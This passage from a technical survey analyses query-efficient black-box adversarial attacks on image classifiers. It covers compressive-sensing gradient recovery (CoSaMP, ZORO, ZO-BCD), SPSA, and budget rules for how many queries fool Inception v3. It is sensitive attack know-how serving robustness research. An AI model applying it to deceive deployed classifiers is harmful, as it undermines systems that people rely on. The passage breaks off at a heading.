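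Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, instead minimise the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Az = y

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve even for long vectors. In the example, the least-squares solution has an l1 norm of 10.4. The l1 norm of g is 7, the lowest of any candidate, so the program returns g exactly.

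Minimising the l1 norm favours sparse vectors because spreading a value over several entries does not reduce the norm. Splitting an entry of 1 into two entries of 0.5 cuts the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the sum of absolute values at 1. Minimising the sum of squares therefore favours many small entries over a few large ones.

### CoSaMP step by step

Greedy algorithms skip the linear program and build up the support directly. Needell and Tropp's CoSaMP ("compressive sampling matching pursuit") is a standard one. The user chooses s, and the algorithm starts from an estimate of zero and repeats five steps. With s = 2, the example goes as follows:

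1. Identification: compute the averaged SP estimate from the slopes, here (2.67, 1.67, 5, −3, 0.67, 2, 0.67, −1.67). Select the 2s largest entries by absolute value, which are in positions 3, 4, 1 and 6.
2. Merging: add the positions that the current estimate already uses. In the first round there are none.
3. Estimation: fit the slopes by least squares with only the selected positions. Six equations in four unknowns give 5 for position 3, 2 for position 6, and zero for positions 1 and 4.
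4. Pruning: keep the s largest values, in positions 3 and 6.
5. Updating: subtract the slopes that the new estimate predicts from the measured ones. Nothing remains, so the algorithm stops.

The SP estimate alone would have misled the attacker. Its two largest entries are in positions 3 and 4, but the true derivative in position 4 is zero, and the crosstalk there is larger than the signal in position 6. CoSaMP selects twice as many positions as it needs, so position 6 remains a candidate until the least-squares fit can separate signal from crosstalk.

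On harder problems, some slope remains unexplained after step 5. The next round starts from that remainder, so it can add a position missed earlier or drop a wrong one. If δ₄ₛ is at most 0.1, each round halves the error, down to a floor that depends on the noise and the tail.

CoSaMP needs only matrix multiplications and small least-squares fits, which makes it faster than l1 minimisation on large problems, but the attacker has to guess s. The basic l1 program doesn't need s, although its version for noisy data needs a bound on the noise.

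### How many measurements

The usual rule is that recovery takes about s log(d/s) measurements. The theory fixes only the order of growth, and the constant depends on the algorithm and on what it has to guarantee. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), who apply CoSaMP to gradients in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, say that a constant of about 1 is typically appropriate. With that constant, natural logarithms and d = 268,203, the rule gives about 790 measurements for s = 100 and about 40,000 if 5 per cent of the entries are nonzero.

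Proven figures are higher. Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, showed that 2s log(d/s) + 5s/4 measurements with normally distributed weights are enough for l1 minimisation to recover a given s-sparse vector. That formula simplifies an integral, and evaluating the integral numerically gives a lower figure, close to the number of measurements at which l1 minimisation actually begins to succeed. Guaranteeing that one matrix works for all s-sparse vectors at once requires more measurements. Rudelson, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, proved a bound of 11.7s(1.5 + log(d/s)).

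| Source of the figure | s = 100 | s = 13,410 (5% of d) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for exact sparsity, 2s | 200 | 26,820 |
| s log(d/s) with constant 1 | 790 | 40,000 |
| l1 minimisation, numerical evaluation | 1,100 | 55,000 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues' formula | 1,700 | 97,000 |
| Rudelson's formula | 11,000 | 705,000 |

So a constant of 1 is about 40 per cent too low for l1 minimisation, even with an exactly sparse gradient and perfect measurements. Rudelson's bound for the 5 per cent case exceeds d, so it does not guarantee any saving.

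The saving depends strongly on s. By the constant-1 rule, estimating a 100-sparse gradient takes 0.3 per cent of the queries needed for a full set of one-sided coordinate differences, while estimating one with 5 per cent of its entries nonzero takes 15 per cent.

### Noise and the tail

Real measurements contain errors, and real vectors have tails. Candes and colleagues proved that l1 minimisation tolerates both. Suppose that y = Ag + e, where the error vector e has length at most η, and let the program accept any z for which ‖Az − y‖ ≤ η. If δ₄ₛ is at most 1/5, the result ĝ satisfies

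‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ 12.04 η + 8.77 ‖g − gₛ‖₁ / √s

The first term comes from measurement noise. Because of the division by √m, η is at least the root-mean-square error of a slope. The slopes are typically about ‖g‖ in size, so an error of 1 per cent in each can put an error of up to 12 per cent into the recovered gradient. Better algorithms can improve the constant but not remove the term. Candes and colleagues point out that even if the support were known in advance, a least-squares fit on it would still be off by roughly η in the worst case.

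The second term is the price of the tail, and it remains even if the measurements are perfect. To shrink it, the attacker has to choose a larger s and pay for more measurements. How much this helps depends on the decay. The figures below are for a vector whose sorted entries are exactly i^(−1/p), with d = 268,203, and are percentages of ‖g‖:

| p | s | Euclidean length of tail | l1 norm of tail, divided by √s | Tail term in the bound |
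|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 4.4% | 26% | 227% |
| 0.9 | 13,410 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

All three cases meet the definition of compressible, but the guarantee is useless in the second. It allows an error of up to 227 per cent, while an estimate of zero would have an error of 100 per cent. The bound is this high because the vector's quarter of a million small entries add up to a large l1 norm, even though the hundred largest entries carry 99.8 per cent of its squared length.

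The bound is probably too pessimistic for an attacker, since it covers the worst vector for a given matrix. An attacker draws the directions at random, independently of the gradient. The small entries then mostly cancel in each slope and act like noise whose size is the Euclidean length of the tail. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery* (Indyk, Price and Woodruff, 2011) cites a guarantee of this type. It states that with some constant times s log(d/s) freshly drawn random measurements, the error is likely to be within a fixed factor of ‖g − gₛ‖. For the second case in the table, that means a small multiple of 4.4 per cent.

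### Why no method can do much better

The s log(d/s) rule is close to a limit on all methods whose measurements are fixed in advance. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues proved this with a packing argument in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011). They start with a large collection of s-sparse vectors of zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least s places. The logarithm of the size of the largest such collection is proportional to s log(d/s). They then surround each vector with a cloud of all the vectors that differ from it by a small tail.

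The clouds can't overlap after measurement. If two did, two vectors with different large entries would give the same y, and a recovery method would have to return one answer close to both, which is impossible because they are too far apart. The measured clouds also all fit inside a copy of one cloud scaled up by a constant factor c. In m dimensions, that copy has cᵐ times the volume of one cloud, so it can hold at most cᵐ of them. Therefore m must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of clouds, and so to s log(d/s).

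Do Ba and colleagues extended the result to random measurements by a different argument. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, as the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stress, because the limit comes from the information in the measurements. However, the proof determines the constant only loosely. For s = 100 and a method allowed twice the smallest possible l1 error, the explicit formula for fixed measurements gives a lower bound of only about 156 measurements, fewer than the 200 needed even for exactly sparse vectors.

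An attacker can also choose each direction after seeing earlier answers. Indyk and colleagues showed that this reduces the number of measurements needed to the order of s log log(d/s). Their method builds on a trick for locating the only nonzero entry in a vector. One measurement gives the sum of all the entries, a second gives the sum with each entry multiplied by its position, and dividing the second by the first gives the position of the nonzero entry. If the vector also has a tail of small entries, they change the ratio, so at first it identifies only a group of positions. The next round measures that group alone, where less of the tail interferes, so it can split the group much more finely.

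Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, proved that the log log factor is unavoidable when s is small. They also cite an earlier result that even adaptive methods need a number of measurements at least proportional to s. For s = 100, log(d/s) is 7.9 and log log(d/s) is 2.1, so adaptive choice might reduce the number of measurements by a factor of about four if the constants were equal. For noisy measurements, Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, found that adaptive choice can't in general reduce the mean squared error by more than a logarithmic factor, although it can help much more when the nonzero entries are large enough to stand out early.

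These limits assume that the entries decay quickly. Kunsch and Wnuk (2026), in *Sharp bounds for non-adaptive randomized approximation of high-dimensional vectors*, studied vectors for which only the sum of the p-th powers of the entries' absolute values is bounded, with p ≥ 2. Such vectors can have much heavier tails than compressible ones. If p > 2 and the measurements are fixed in advance, the number needed just to find the largest entries grows as d^(1−2/p) log d. At p = 4 the first factor is √d, or about 518 for an Inception-sized image, whereas a compressible vector would need only the logarithmic factor.

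## Methods that combine simultaneous perturbation with sparse recovery

Measuring the slopes of the loss along m random directions takes m + 1 queries, including one for L(x). Borkar and colleagues tried to reduce this number by applying simultaneous perturbation to the measurements, so that one evaluation contributes to all m. Later methods use each random-sign perturbation as a single measurement, which is simpler and takes far fewer queries.

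### One evaluation for all m measurements

Borkar and colleagues had expensive simulations in mind, where a single function value can take a long time to compute. In the notation used so far, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw m vectors a₁, …, aₘ with normally distributed entries and keep them fixed. They are the rows of the measurement matrix A.
2. Draw m random signs Δ₁, …, Δₘ and evaluate the loss at x + h(Δ₁a₁ + … + Δₘaₘ). Subtract L(x) and divide by h.
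3. Divide the result by Δᵢ to estimate the i-th measurement, aᵢ · g. Do this for every i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 k times with fresh signs, and average the k estimates of each measurement.
5. Find the vector with the smallest l1 norm that matches the averages to within the expected error.

Steps 2 and 3 are Spall's estimator with m measurements in place of d derivatives, and they have the same crosstalk. The estimate of the i-th measurement is

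yᵢ = aᵢ · g + Σ ΔᵢΔⱼ(aⱼ · g) + …

where the sum runs over every j other than i, and the omitted terms vanish as h shrinks. The eight-coordinate example in the previous section had six slopes: 7, −7, 7, 3, −3 and −3. If all six signs happen to be positive, the combined slope is 4, and the estimate of every measurement is 4. If the signs happen to match those of the slopes, the combined slope is 30, and the estimates are 30, −30, 30, 30, −30 and −30. Only the average over many draws approaches the true values.

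The first test used 25,000 coordinates and 50 measurements. The error fell as k rose, and for every k tested, the method beat an average of k plain SP estimates. That average is a weak baseline, because by the error formula for SP, its error at k = 100 is still about 16 times as long as the gradient. In the combined method, the 50 measurements interfere only with one another, and after 100 repetitions the interference is about 0.7 times the length of the measurement vector.

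Fifty measurements are also too few for the paper's recovery theorem, which requires at least 62 for 25,000 coordinates, even if only three entries of the gradient are nonzero.

### What the repetitions cost

The combined method never needs fewer evaluations than measuring the m slopes one at a time, unless the attacker accepts interference as large as the signal. Replacing g by Ag and d by m in the SP error formula gives an average squared error of

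(m − 1)‖Ag‖² / k

after k repetitions. The interference therefore matches the signal at k = m − 1, and reducing it to a tenth of the signal takes a hundred times as many repetitions. Each repetition costs one evaluation, plus one evaluation of L(x) that all the repetitions share. The table gives the total number of evaluations, with m = 790 standing for a 100-sparse gradient on Inception v3.

| Measurements m | One at a time, no interference | Combined, interference 100% of signal | Combined, 10% | Combined, 1% |
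|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 50 | 4,901 | 490,001 |
| 790 | 791 | 790 | 78,901 | 7,890,001 |

The last entry in the table is 29 times the cost of measuring every coordinate by one-sided differences.

In another test, Borkar and colleagues estimated the average outer product of a gradient with itself from up to 25 sample points, using 100 measurements and 100 repetitions at each point. This took 101 evaluations per point, and the interference was about as large as the signal. The same number of evaluations would have been enough to measure all 100 slopes separately, without interference. The paper compares the combined method with plain SP, exact gradients and a regression method called sparse gradient learning, but not with this simpler alternative.

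The paper's theorem demands far more repetitions than the error formula does. To keep the length of the error vector below t with high probability, it requires

k > (2m³C²/t²) log(2/ϵ)

where C is at least as large as any single measurement and the probability of failure is at most ϵm. For a fixed t this grows as m³. Part of the growth comes from the longer measurement vector, since ‖Ag‖² itself grows in proportion to m, and part comes from a loose step in the proof, which requires every component of the error to be below t/m when t/√m would do. For 50 measurements, interference of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem asks for at least 3.8 million repetitions, whereas the average error reaches that level after 4,900. Borkar and colleagues also restate the bound in a form where k grows only as s log(d/s), but that version lets the tolerated error t grow in proportion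 to m.

### Dropping the repetitions

Borkar and colleagues argue that gradient descent doesn't need the repetitions, which they acknowledge may seem to defeat the purpose. They say its many small steps already average out errors, so it can use k = 1, which needs two evaluations per step, and they report good results without the repetitions. On a 25,000-dimensional test function, descent with exact gradients took 9,000 seconds, their method took 489, and a version that stopped each l1 minimisation early took 39. These are computing times and don't show how many evaluations each method used.

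The argument works for plain SPSA but is doubtful once a recovery step is added. With k = 1, all m estimates have the same absolute value because they all come from one combined slope. The l1 program then has no information about where the large entries of g are. It returns that slope multiplied by a vector that depends on the random signs and the matrix A. The interference averages to zero in the measurements, but it need not do so in the recovered gradients, because l1 minimisation is not linear. Borkar and colleagues give this reason for averaging before the recovery step in the full algorithm. Without the repetitions, the method is essentially another random-direction search, and any saving in evaluations must come from the simultaneous perturbation.

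### ZORO: one random direction, one measurement

ZORO, the method of Cai and colleagues, avoids the interference by evaluating the loss separately along each direction:

1. Choose a sparsity level s and set m to about s log(d/s). Draw m random sign vectors z₁, …, zₘ.
2. Query L(x) and L(x + hzᵢ) for every i, and compute the m slopes.
3. Run CoSaMP on the slopes to get an estimate ĝ with at most s nonzero entries.
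4. Move from x to x − αĝ (or x + αĝ, to raise the loss). Apply any constraint known in advance, such as a permitted range for each coordinate, and return to step 2.

Enforcing the constraint in step 4 takes no queries. For a 100-sparse gradient on Inception v3, each round costs about 791 queries.

ZORO draws its directions once and reuses them in every round. This is safe for sparse gradients because a matrix with the restricted isometry property works for all sparse vectors at once. It is a poor choice for a dense gradient because, if g hardly changes between rounds, the second round measures nearly the same m slopes as the first and adds almost no information about the rest of g. SPSA keeps adding information because it draws fresh directions each round.

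The convergence theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The gradient is s-sparse or compressible at every x. The positions of its large entries may change from point to point.
- The absolute values of all the second derivatives add up to at most some constant H. The curvature error in a one-sided slope along a sign vector is then at most hH/2.
- The gradient changes at a limited rate, and a minimum exists.
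- The error in each answer has a fixed upper limit. It may be systematic or even malicious, but it sets a floor below which the theorems promise no further progress.

For compressible gradients, s must also be large enough to make the tail small. In the theorem for convex losses, the tail may contribute an error of at most 35 per cent of ‖g‖. With the constants that Cai and colleagues quote, a gradient with decay exponent p = 0.5 meets this condition at s = 15, which takes about 150 queries per round on an Inception-sized image. At p = 0.9, s must be about 13,600, which takes about 40,500 queries per round.

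### How the cost grows with dimension

For a convex loss that meets these assumptions, ZORO needs on the order of s log(d)/γ queries to get within a chosen accuracy γ of the minimum. If the loss also rises at least quadratically with distance from the set of minimisers, the factor 1/γ improves to log(1/γ). The loss in an attack is not convex, so the guarantee is weaker. If the gradients are exactly sparse, ZORO needs on the order of s log(d)/γ² queries to find a point where the gradient's length is at most γ. Each bound is the number of steps that gradient descent needs multiplied by m, so sparsity reduces the queries per step but not the number of steps.

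A logarithmic dependence on d seems to contradict a known lower bound. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied methods that see function values with random noise of variance σ². They proved that after T evaluations, any such method will on some strongly convex function still be above the minimum by an average of at least

c√(dσ²/T)

for some constant c. Getting within γ therefore takes a number of evaluations proportional to dσ²/γ².

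Their proof uses a family of identical bowl-shaped functions, each centred on a different corner of a small d-dimensional cube. To find the minimum, a method must identify which of at least 2^(d/8) corners is the centre, and each noisy function value provides little information about that. Each function depends on every coordinate, so its gradients are dense. Cai and colleagues prove that a function whose gradient is sparse everywhere can't be strongly convex, because it is always locally flat in some direction. Functions with sparse gradients therefore lie outside the family used in the lower bound, so the two results are compatible.

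The lower bound also depends on the noise and becomes trivial when σ is zero. Jamieson and colleagues note that without noise, methods using only function values can match gradient methods up to a low-order polynomial factor in d.

*Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2017) had already used random-sign queries as measurements of a sparse gradient. It recovers the gradient with the lasso, a regression that minimises the squared misfit plus a penalty λ‖g‖₁. The regression treats L(x)/h as one more unknown, so the method needs no separate query at x. The positions of the large entries may change from point to point, as in ZORO, but the guarantee requires on the order of s² log d queries per gradient. Ignoring constants, that is 125,000 queries for s = 100 on an Inception-sized image, and it exceeds d when s is above about 146.

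According to Cai and colleagues, the lasso also has two practical drawbacks. Its penalty pulls the estimated entries towards zero, and the right λ depends on the length of the gradient, which shrinks as the search approaches a minimum. When they kept λ fixed, the estimates deteriorated until the search stopped making progress.

### A disputed claim about plain random directions

Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018) claim in *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* that if the gradient is s-sparse everywhere, ordinary descent along random Gaussian directions adapts to the sparsity without a recovery step. The number of queries would then depend only logarithmically on d.

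Balasubramanian and Ghadimi's argument uses a smoothed version of the loss, the average of L(x + νu) over normally distributed u, where ν sets the amount of smoothing. Gradient estimates built from Gaussian random directions equal, on average, the gradient of this smoothed loss. That gradient is an average of gradients of L, each of them s-sparse, and they concluded that the average must be s-sparse too.

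This is false if the support moves, because an average of sparse vectors with different supports has nonzero entries in all of them. Consider

L = max(0, x₃)² x₁ + max(0, −x₃)² x₂

The loss depends on x₁ and x₃ when x₃ is positive, and on x₂ and x₃ when x₃ is negative. At most two of its three partial derivatives are therefore nonzero at any point. But smoothing averages the loss over points on both sides of x₃ = 0, so the smoothed loss has positive derivatives in x₁ and x₂ everywhere and a nonzero derivative in x₃ at almost every point.

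Cai and colleagues proved the general version of this and traced the error through the proof. As far as they can tell, the convergence theorems can be repaired only by assuming that the support is the same at every x. The claim may well be right for a problem where only s coordinates ever matter, but it doesn't cover a classifier whose relevant pixels change with the image.

The bounds for reaching a point within γ of the minimum compare as follows, leaving out constants:

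| Source | What it assumes about the gradient | Order of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Jamieson and colleagues (lower bound) | No sparsity, noisy answers | d/γ² |
| Wang and colleagues | s-sparse, support may move | s log³(d)/γ³ |
| Balasubramanian and Ghadimi | s-sparse, support must stay fixed | s log²(d)/γ² |
| Cai and colleagues (ZORO) | s-sparse or compressible, support may move | s log(d)/γ, down to the noise floor |

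The second and third rows give the rates as Cai and colleagues summarise them. ZORO's dependence on γ is better partly because noise is treated differently. The other results hold for any target accuracy if the noise averages to zero, whereas ZORO's guarantee holds only down to the floor.

### When nobody knows how sparse the gradient is

An attacker seldom knows s, which may change during the search. Cai and colleagues observed that gradients become less compressible near a minimum, so they proposed an adaptive version, AdaZORO. It first assumes that the support hasn't changed since the last step, makes s perturbed queries and fits the slopes by least squares on the old support. If the residual is too large, it adds queries up to the usual m and runs CoSaMP. If that also fits badly, it raises s by one, adds more queries and tries again, keeping all the earlier query results. In the worst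 case, each step takes on the order of d queries.

As printed, the first check can't detect that the support has moved, because fitting s slopes with s unknowns nearly always gives a perfect fit either way. An attacker would need more slopes than unknowns, as in the later check.

Cai and colleagues tested AdaZORO on minimising the risk of a portfolio of 225 assets. It needed about half as many queries as SPSA, a fifth as many as coordinate differences and 20 per cent fewer than the lasso method. Its estimated gradients had between 40 and 72 nonzero entries, so the gradient in this problem was only moderately sparse.

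AdaZORO has no convergence guarantee, but Grapiglia and McKenzie (2025) give one for a different scheme, ZORO-FA, in *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients*. Each step starts with a small guess for s and a large step size. The algorithm estimates the gradient and tests the estimate by taking a trial step, which it accepts if the loss drops by a set amount. Otherwise, it doubles the guess for s, halves the step size and measures again. Once the number of measurements would reach d, it switches to one-sided coordinate differences.

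This fallback makes the method safe for dense gradients, but it requires more queries. Every step starts again from the small guess, and each new attempt uses a different h and therefore new queries. On a dense gradient, the failed attempts can use nearly 2d queries before the method starts the d queries for coordinate differences.

ZORO-FA is guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient's length is at most γ within on the order of s log(d)/γ² queries if the gradients are compressible enough, and d²/γ² if they are not. The d² arises because, if s has to grow by a factor of order d, up to logarithms, the step size can shrink by the same factor, so the search may take about d times as many steps at d queries each. Starting with d/4 measurements lowers the second bound to order d/γ², but gives up most of the queries that compressibility could save.

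The proven constants are too large to guarantee a saving in queries on images, so evidence for one has to come from experiments. Grapiglia and McKenzie's theorem requires b s log d measurements, where the constant b has to be about 2,000 or more at d = 268,203. The number of measurements is then below d only if s is ten or less. In their experiments they set b to 1 or less, as Cai and colleagues did, and the recovery usually worked.

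One set of tests used 1,000 coordinates and gradients with about 30 nonzero entries. ZORO and AdaZORO received the correct s, while ZORO-FA started from a guess of 20. ZORO-FA still reached lower values than all six competitors. ZORO and AdaZORO made fast progress at first and then stalled, because they can't reduce their step size or h.

Grapiglia and McKenzie also used a standard collection of test functions that weren't designed to be sparse, with 100, 500 and 1,000 variables. ZORO and AdaZORO did badly and solved none of the 100-variable problems to the required accuracy. ZORO-FA did well, as did two methods that don't use sparsity. One of them, a decades-old search called Nelder–Mead that compares function values, took 10 to 100 times as long to run. Part of ZORO-FA's lead over the older sparse methods came from its adjustable step size, so these results don't isolate the effect of sparse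 recovery.

### Working in blocks

Sparse recovery also requires memory and computing time. At d = 268,203, with 5 per cent of the gradient's entries nonzero, ZORO's table of random signs has about 40,000 rows and 10.7 billion entries, and CoSaMP repeatedly multiplies by this table. Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, reduce the memory and computing time by dividing the coordinates at random into J equal blocks. Their method, ZO-BCD, picks one block at random, perturbs only that block's coordinates, recovers their part of the gradient and updates them.

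Random assignment spreads the nonzero entries fairly evenly, so each block should contain about s/J of them. ZO-BCD allows for 10 per cent more and takes about (1.1s/J) log(d/J) measurements per block. With 100 blocks, the table in the example above shrinks to about 3 million entries. A second version needs even less memory because it draws one random sign vector per block and uses shifted copies of it as the other directions.

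Each ZO-BCD update uses fewer queries but changes only one block, so the total number of queries doesn't fall. In the same example, one update takes about 1,165 queries, and visiting all 100 blocks once takes about 116,000, compared with 40,000 for a full ZORO gradient. In the theory, this difference is a logarithmic factor. Updating after each block may make up some of it, because each later update starts from a point that already includes the earlier ones.

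The guarantee for ZO-BCD assumes exact sparsity, and Cai, Lou and colleagues leave open whether random blocks inherit approximate sparsity. The guarantee also needs many nonzero entries per block. Their synthetic tests divide 200 nonzero entries among five blocks, an average of 40 each, and set the limit at 42 per block. About a third of blocks would exceed that limit by chance, and the theorem's bound on the probability of failure is above 1. ZO-BCD converged anyway, probably because missing a few entries in one update does little harm.

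### Fixed and moving support

Cai and colleagues' first synthetic test used a quadratic function of 200 coordinates, only 20 of which affected its value. ZORO, constrained to nonnegative coordinates, needed a third as many queries as SPSA and a tenth as many as coordinate differences. Its lead was smaller without the constraint.

The constraint helped ZORO considerably on this problem. The function is smallest when the 20 relevant coordinates are all zero, which is on the boundary of the constraint, so setting a negative coordinate to zero puts it at its best value without any queries. SPSA ran without the constraint, so the one-third figure overstates what sparse recovery contributed.

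Cai, Lou and colleagues ran a larger comparison on two functions with 20,000 coordinates and 200 nonzero derivatives. In the first function, the same 200 coordinates mattered everywhere, and SPSA needed roughly as many queries as ZORO and ZO-BCD. The second function was half the sum of the 200 largest squared coordinates, so the relevant coordinates changed as the search moved, and SPSA did far worse.

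The tie follows from the curvature penalty on SP steps, which grows with the number of directions in which the loss curves. In the simplest fixed-support loss, half the sum of the squares of the first s coordinates, only s directions curve. The loss therefore falls on average for any step size α below 2/s, and about s SP steps of the best size make as much progress as one exact-gradient step. Each SP step takes two queries, so this requires about 400 queries for s = 200, whereas ZORO needs about 920 to estimate one gradient. SPSA therefore benefits from sparsity without a recovery step, and this part of Balasubramanian and Ghadimi's claim still holds. Borkar and colleagues' optimisation test offered a similar advantage, because its loss depended on x through at most six numbers.

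When the support moves, the movement in the other coordinates is no longer harmless. A coordinate outside the current top 200 receives a random push at every step, and once it has grown large enough it joins the top 200 and raises the loss. The quantity to watch is therefore half the squared length of the whole vector x, which changes on average by

−α‖g‖² + (α²/2) d‖g‖²

This grows unless α is below 2/d. The loss must eventually grow too, because the 200 largest squares always make up at least 200/d of the total. The step-size limit of 2/d is 100 times lower than the limit of 2/s in the fixed-support case. Averaging several directions per step raises both limits. Cai, Lou and colleagues found that SPSA diverged on this function unless they cut its step size to 0.01, whereas ZO-BCD ran with a step size of 0.9 on both functions.

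ZORO and ZO-BCD avoid the problem by setting most entries of the estimated gradient to exactly zero, which leaves those coordinates unchanged. However, a ZORO step changes at most s coordinates, so a search that has to shrink all 20,000 takes at least 100 steps and 92,000 queries. Cai and colleagues found that ZORO's query count rose much more slowly with d than SPSA's on a similar function with s = 20, but that count can't remain logarithmic in d if nearly every coordinate has to change at some point.

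How much moving irrelevant coordinates weakens an attack also depends on the distance limit. Under an l∞ limit, changing a pixel that doesn't affect the loss doesn't reduce how much other pixels can change. Under an l2 limit, SPSA uses most of the allowed distance on pixels that don't affect the loss, even if the support never changes.

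## How accurate a gradient an attack needs

Compressive sensing is designed to reconstruct the gradient g, and its guarantees limit the distance between the estimate and g. An attacker needs only a direction that raises the loss enough to change the label. Suppose an estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.08 with g. Even with the best possible scaling, its error is 99.7 per cent of the gradient's length, barely better than the 100 per cent error of an estimate of zero. Yet a step in its direction may be enough to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier on a typical photograph.

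Ilyas and colleagues therefore define the attacker's task as finding a unit vector whose average inner product with g is as large as possible. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) judge an estimate by its error after the best rescaling, because attacks usually use only its direction.

### One step with mostly random signs

To see how accurate a gradient a single-step attack needs, Ilyas and colleagues took the true gradient signs for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept some of the signs and set the rest at random. They then moved every pixel value by 0.05 in the resulting direction. When they kept a random 20 per cent of the signs, the classifier got more than 60 per cent of the images wrong.

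A linear loss shows why such a rough direction can work. Half of the coin flips give the correct sign by chance, so about 60 per cent of all the signs are correct. The gains and losses from the coin flips cancel almost exactly, leaving the gain from the 20 per cent of signs that were kept. With all the signs correct, the step would gain 0.05 times the sum of the absolute derivatives. With only 20 per cent kept, it gains a fifth of that, as much as a perfect step of 0.01.

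The attacker does better still if the correct signs belong to the largest derivatives. If the derivatives are normally distributed, the largest 20 per cent supply 44 per cent of the full gain. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment on ImageNet and two sets of smaller images. Getting the signs of the largest 30 per cent right was enough for a misclassification rate of about 70 per cent on all three.

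The original figure may include images that the classifier misclassified even without an attack. In the replication, the classifier misclassified 208 of 1,000 ImageNet images before any attack. If the share was the same in the original sample, the step flipped about half of the images it had classified correctly. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly excluded misclassified images and still describe their ImageNet curve as similar.

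Complete attacks also work with rough gradient estimates. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the cosine similarity between its estimated and true gradients was 0.36 for untargeted attacks and 0.23 for targeted ones. ZOO's coordinate-wise estimates reached 0.40 and 0.36, but took about seven times as many queries.

### A budget rule for an l2 limit

The rule below and the break-even point that follows from it are calculations made here, not published results. Suppose the loss is linear and the shortest step along g that flips the label is a fraction r of the permitted length ε. The attack then needs a gain of rε‖g‖. A step of length ε along an estimate with cosine c gains cε‖g‖, so the attack succeeds if c is at least r. Since q random directions give a cosine of about √(q/d), the attacker needs

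q ≈ r²d

directions, at one or two queries each.

A realistic r can be estimated from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018), which tested white-box attacks on 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. An established attack by Carlini and Wagner needed a median l2 change of 0.398, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly allow a change of 5 on the same network, so r is about 0.08. With d = 268,203, the rule gives about 1,700 directions, or 0.64 per cent of d. The paper's other two attacks needed median changes of 0.32 and 0.27, which would reduce the number of directions to about 1,100 or 760.

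The estimate is realistic for this limit. Ilyas and colleagues' NES attack uses two queries per direction and averaged 2,938 queries on the images where it succeeded.

The same scaling follows from a theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) about perturbations confined to a random m-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, the shortest such perturbation that changes the label is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest in the whole d-dimensional space. Setting this factor to 1/r gives m = r²d.

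Fawzi and colleagues checked the factor on two ImageNet networks, using subspaces as small as d/100. The required length was on average within 4 per cent of the prediction, which corresponds to about 8 per cent more directions. The example above uses a subspace of about d/156, slightly outside the tested range. Their search had access to the networks' gradients, so the results confirm the geometry but don't show how well a query attack would perform.

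Attacking a larger image doesn't necessarily take more queries. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) attacks text-recognition models with q random directions per step, which takes 2q queries, and describes this number as independent of d. That is true of each step, but q directions give a less accurate gradient estimate as d grows, so the total number of queries stays constant only if r falls as 1/√d. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem for untrained networks suggests that it might, as long as the permitted change is a fixed fraction of the image's length.

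### The break-even point

Exact sparse recovery takes about s log(d/s) measurements, so it beats random directions only if

s log(d/s) < r²d

For r = 0.08 and d = 268,203, this requires s to be below about 245, or 0.09 per cent of the input. Setting the constant in the recovery rule to 1 favours sparse recovery. The break-even value of s falls to about 165 with the number of measurements at which l1 minimisation actually begins to work, and to about 100 with Chandrasekaran and colleagues' proven formula.

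Dividing both sides by d shows that the break-even share of the input depends only on r. The table applies the rule to Rony and colleagues' results, with a limit of 5. The targeted figures are means instead of medians, and the last row is hypothetical.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Smallest l2 change | r | Random directions | Break-even s | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1,700 | 245 | 0.09% |
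| Targeted, average class | 0.84 | 0.17 | 7,600 | 1,500 | 0.55% |
| Targeted, hardest class | 1.22 | 0.24 | 16,100 | 3,800 | 1.4% |
| Untargeted, model five times as robust | 2.0 | 0.40 | 42,900 | 14,800 | 5.5% |

Sparsity can save more queries as r grows, because the number of queries that random directions need rises with the square of r. A tighter limit on the perturbation has the same effect as a harder target. The factor of five in the last row comes from tests on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images. Rony and colleagues found a median change of 0.12 for an ordinary network there and 0.58 for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The adversarially trained network that Rony and colleagues built raised the median to 0.82.

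When r exceeds 1, even the exact gradient is not enough. With an l2 limit of 0.5, Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 56 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest white-box attack on each image. A better gradient estimate is unlikely to help an attack on those images.

Below the break-even point, the saving starts out modest and grows as the gradient gets sparser. A 100-sparse gradient takes about 790 to 1,100 measurements, roughly half as many as the 1,700 random directions. A gradient with only ten nonzero derivatives takes about 100 measurements by the constant-1 rule, a 17-fold saving.

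### Curvature

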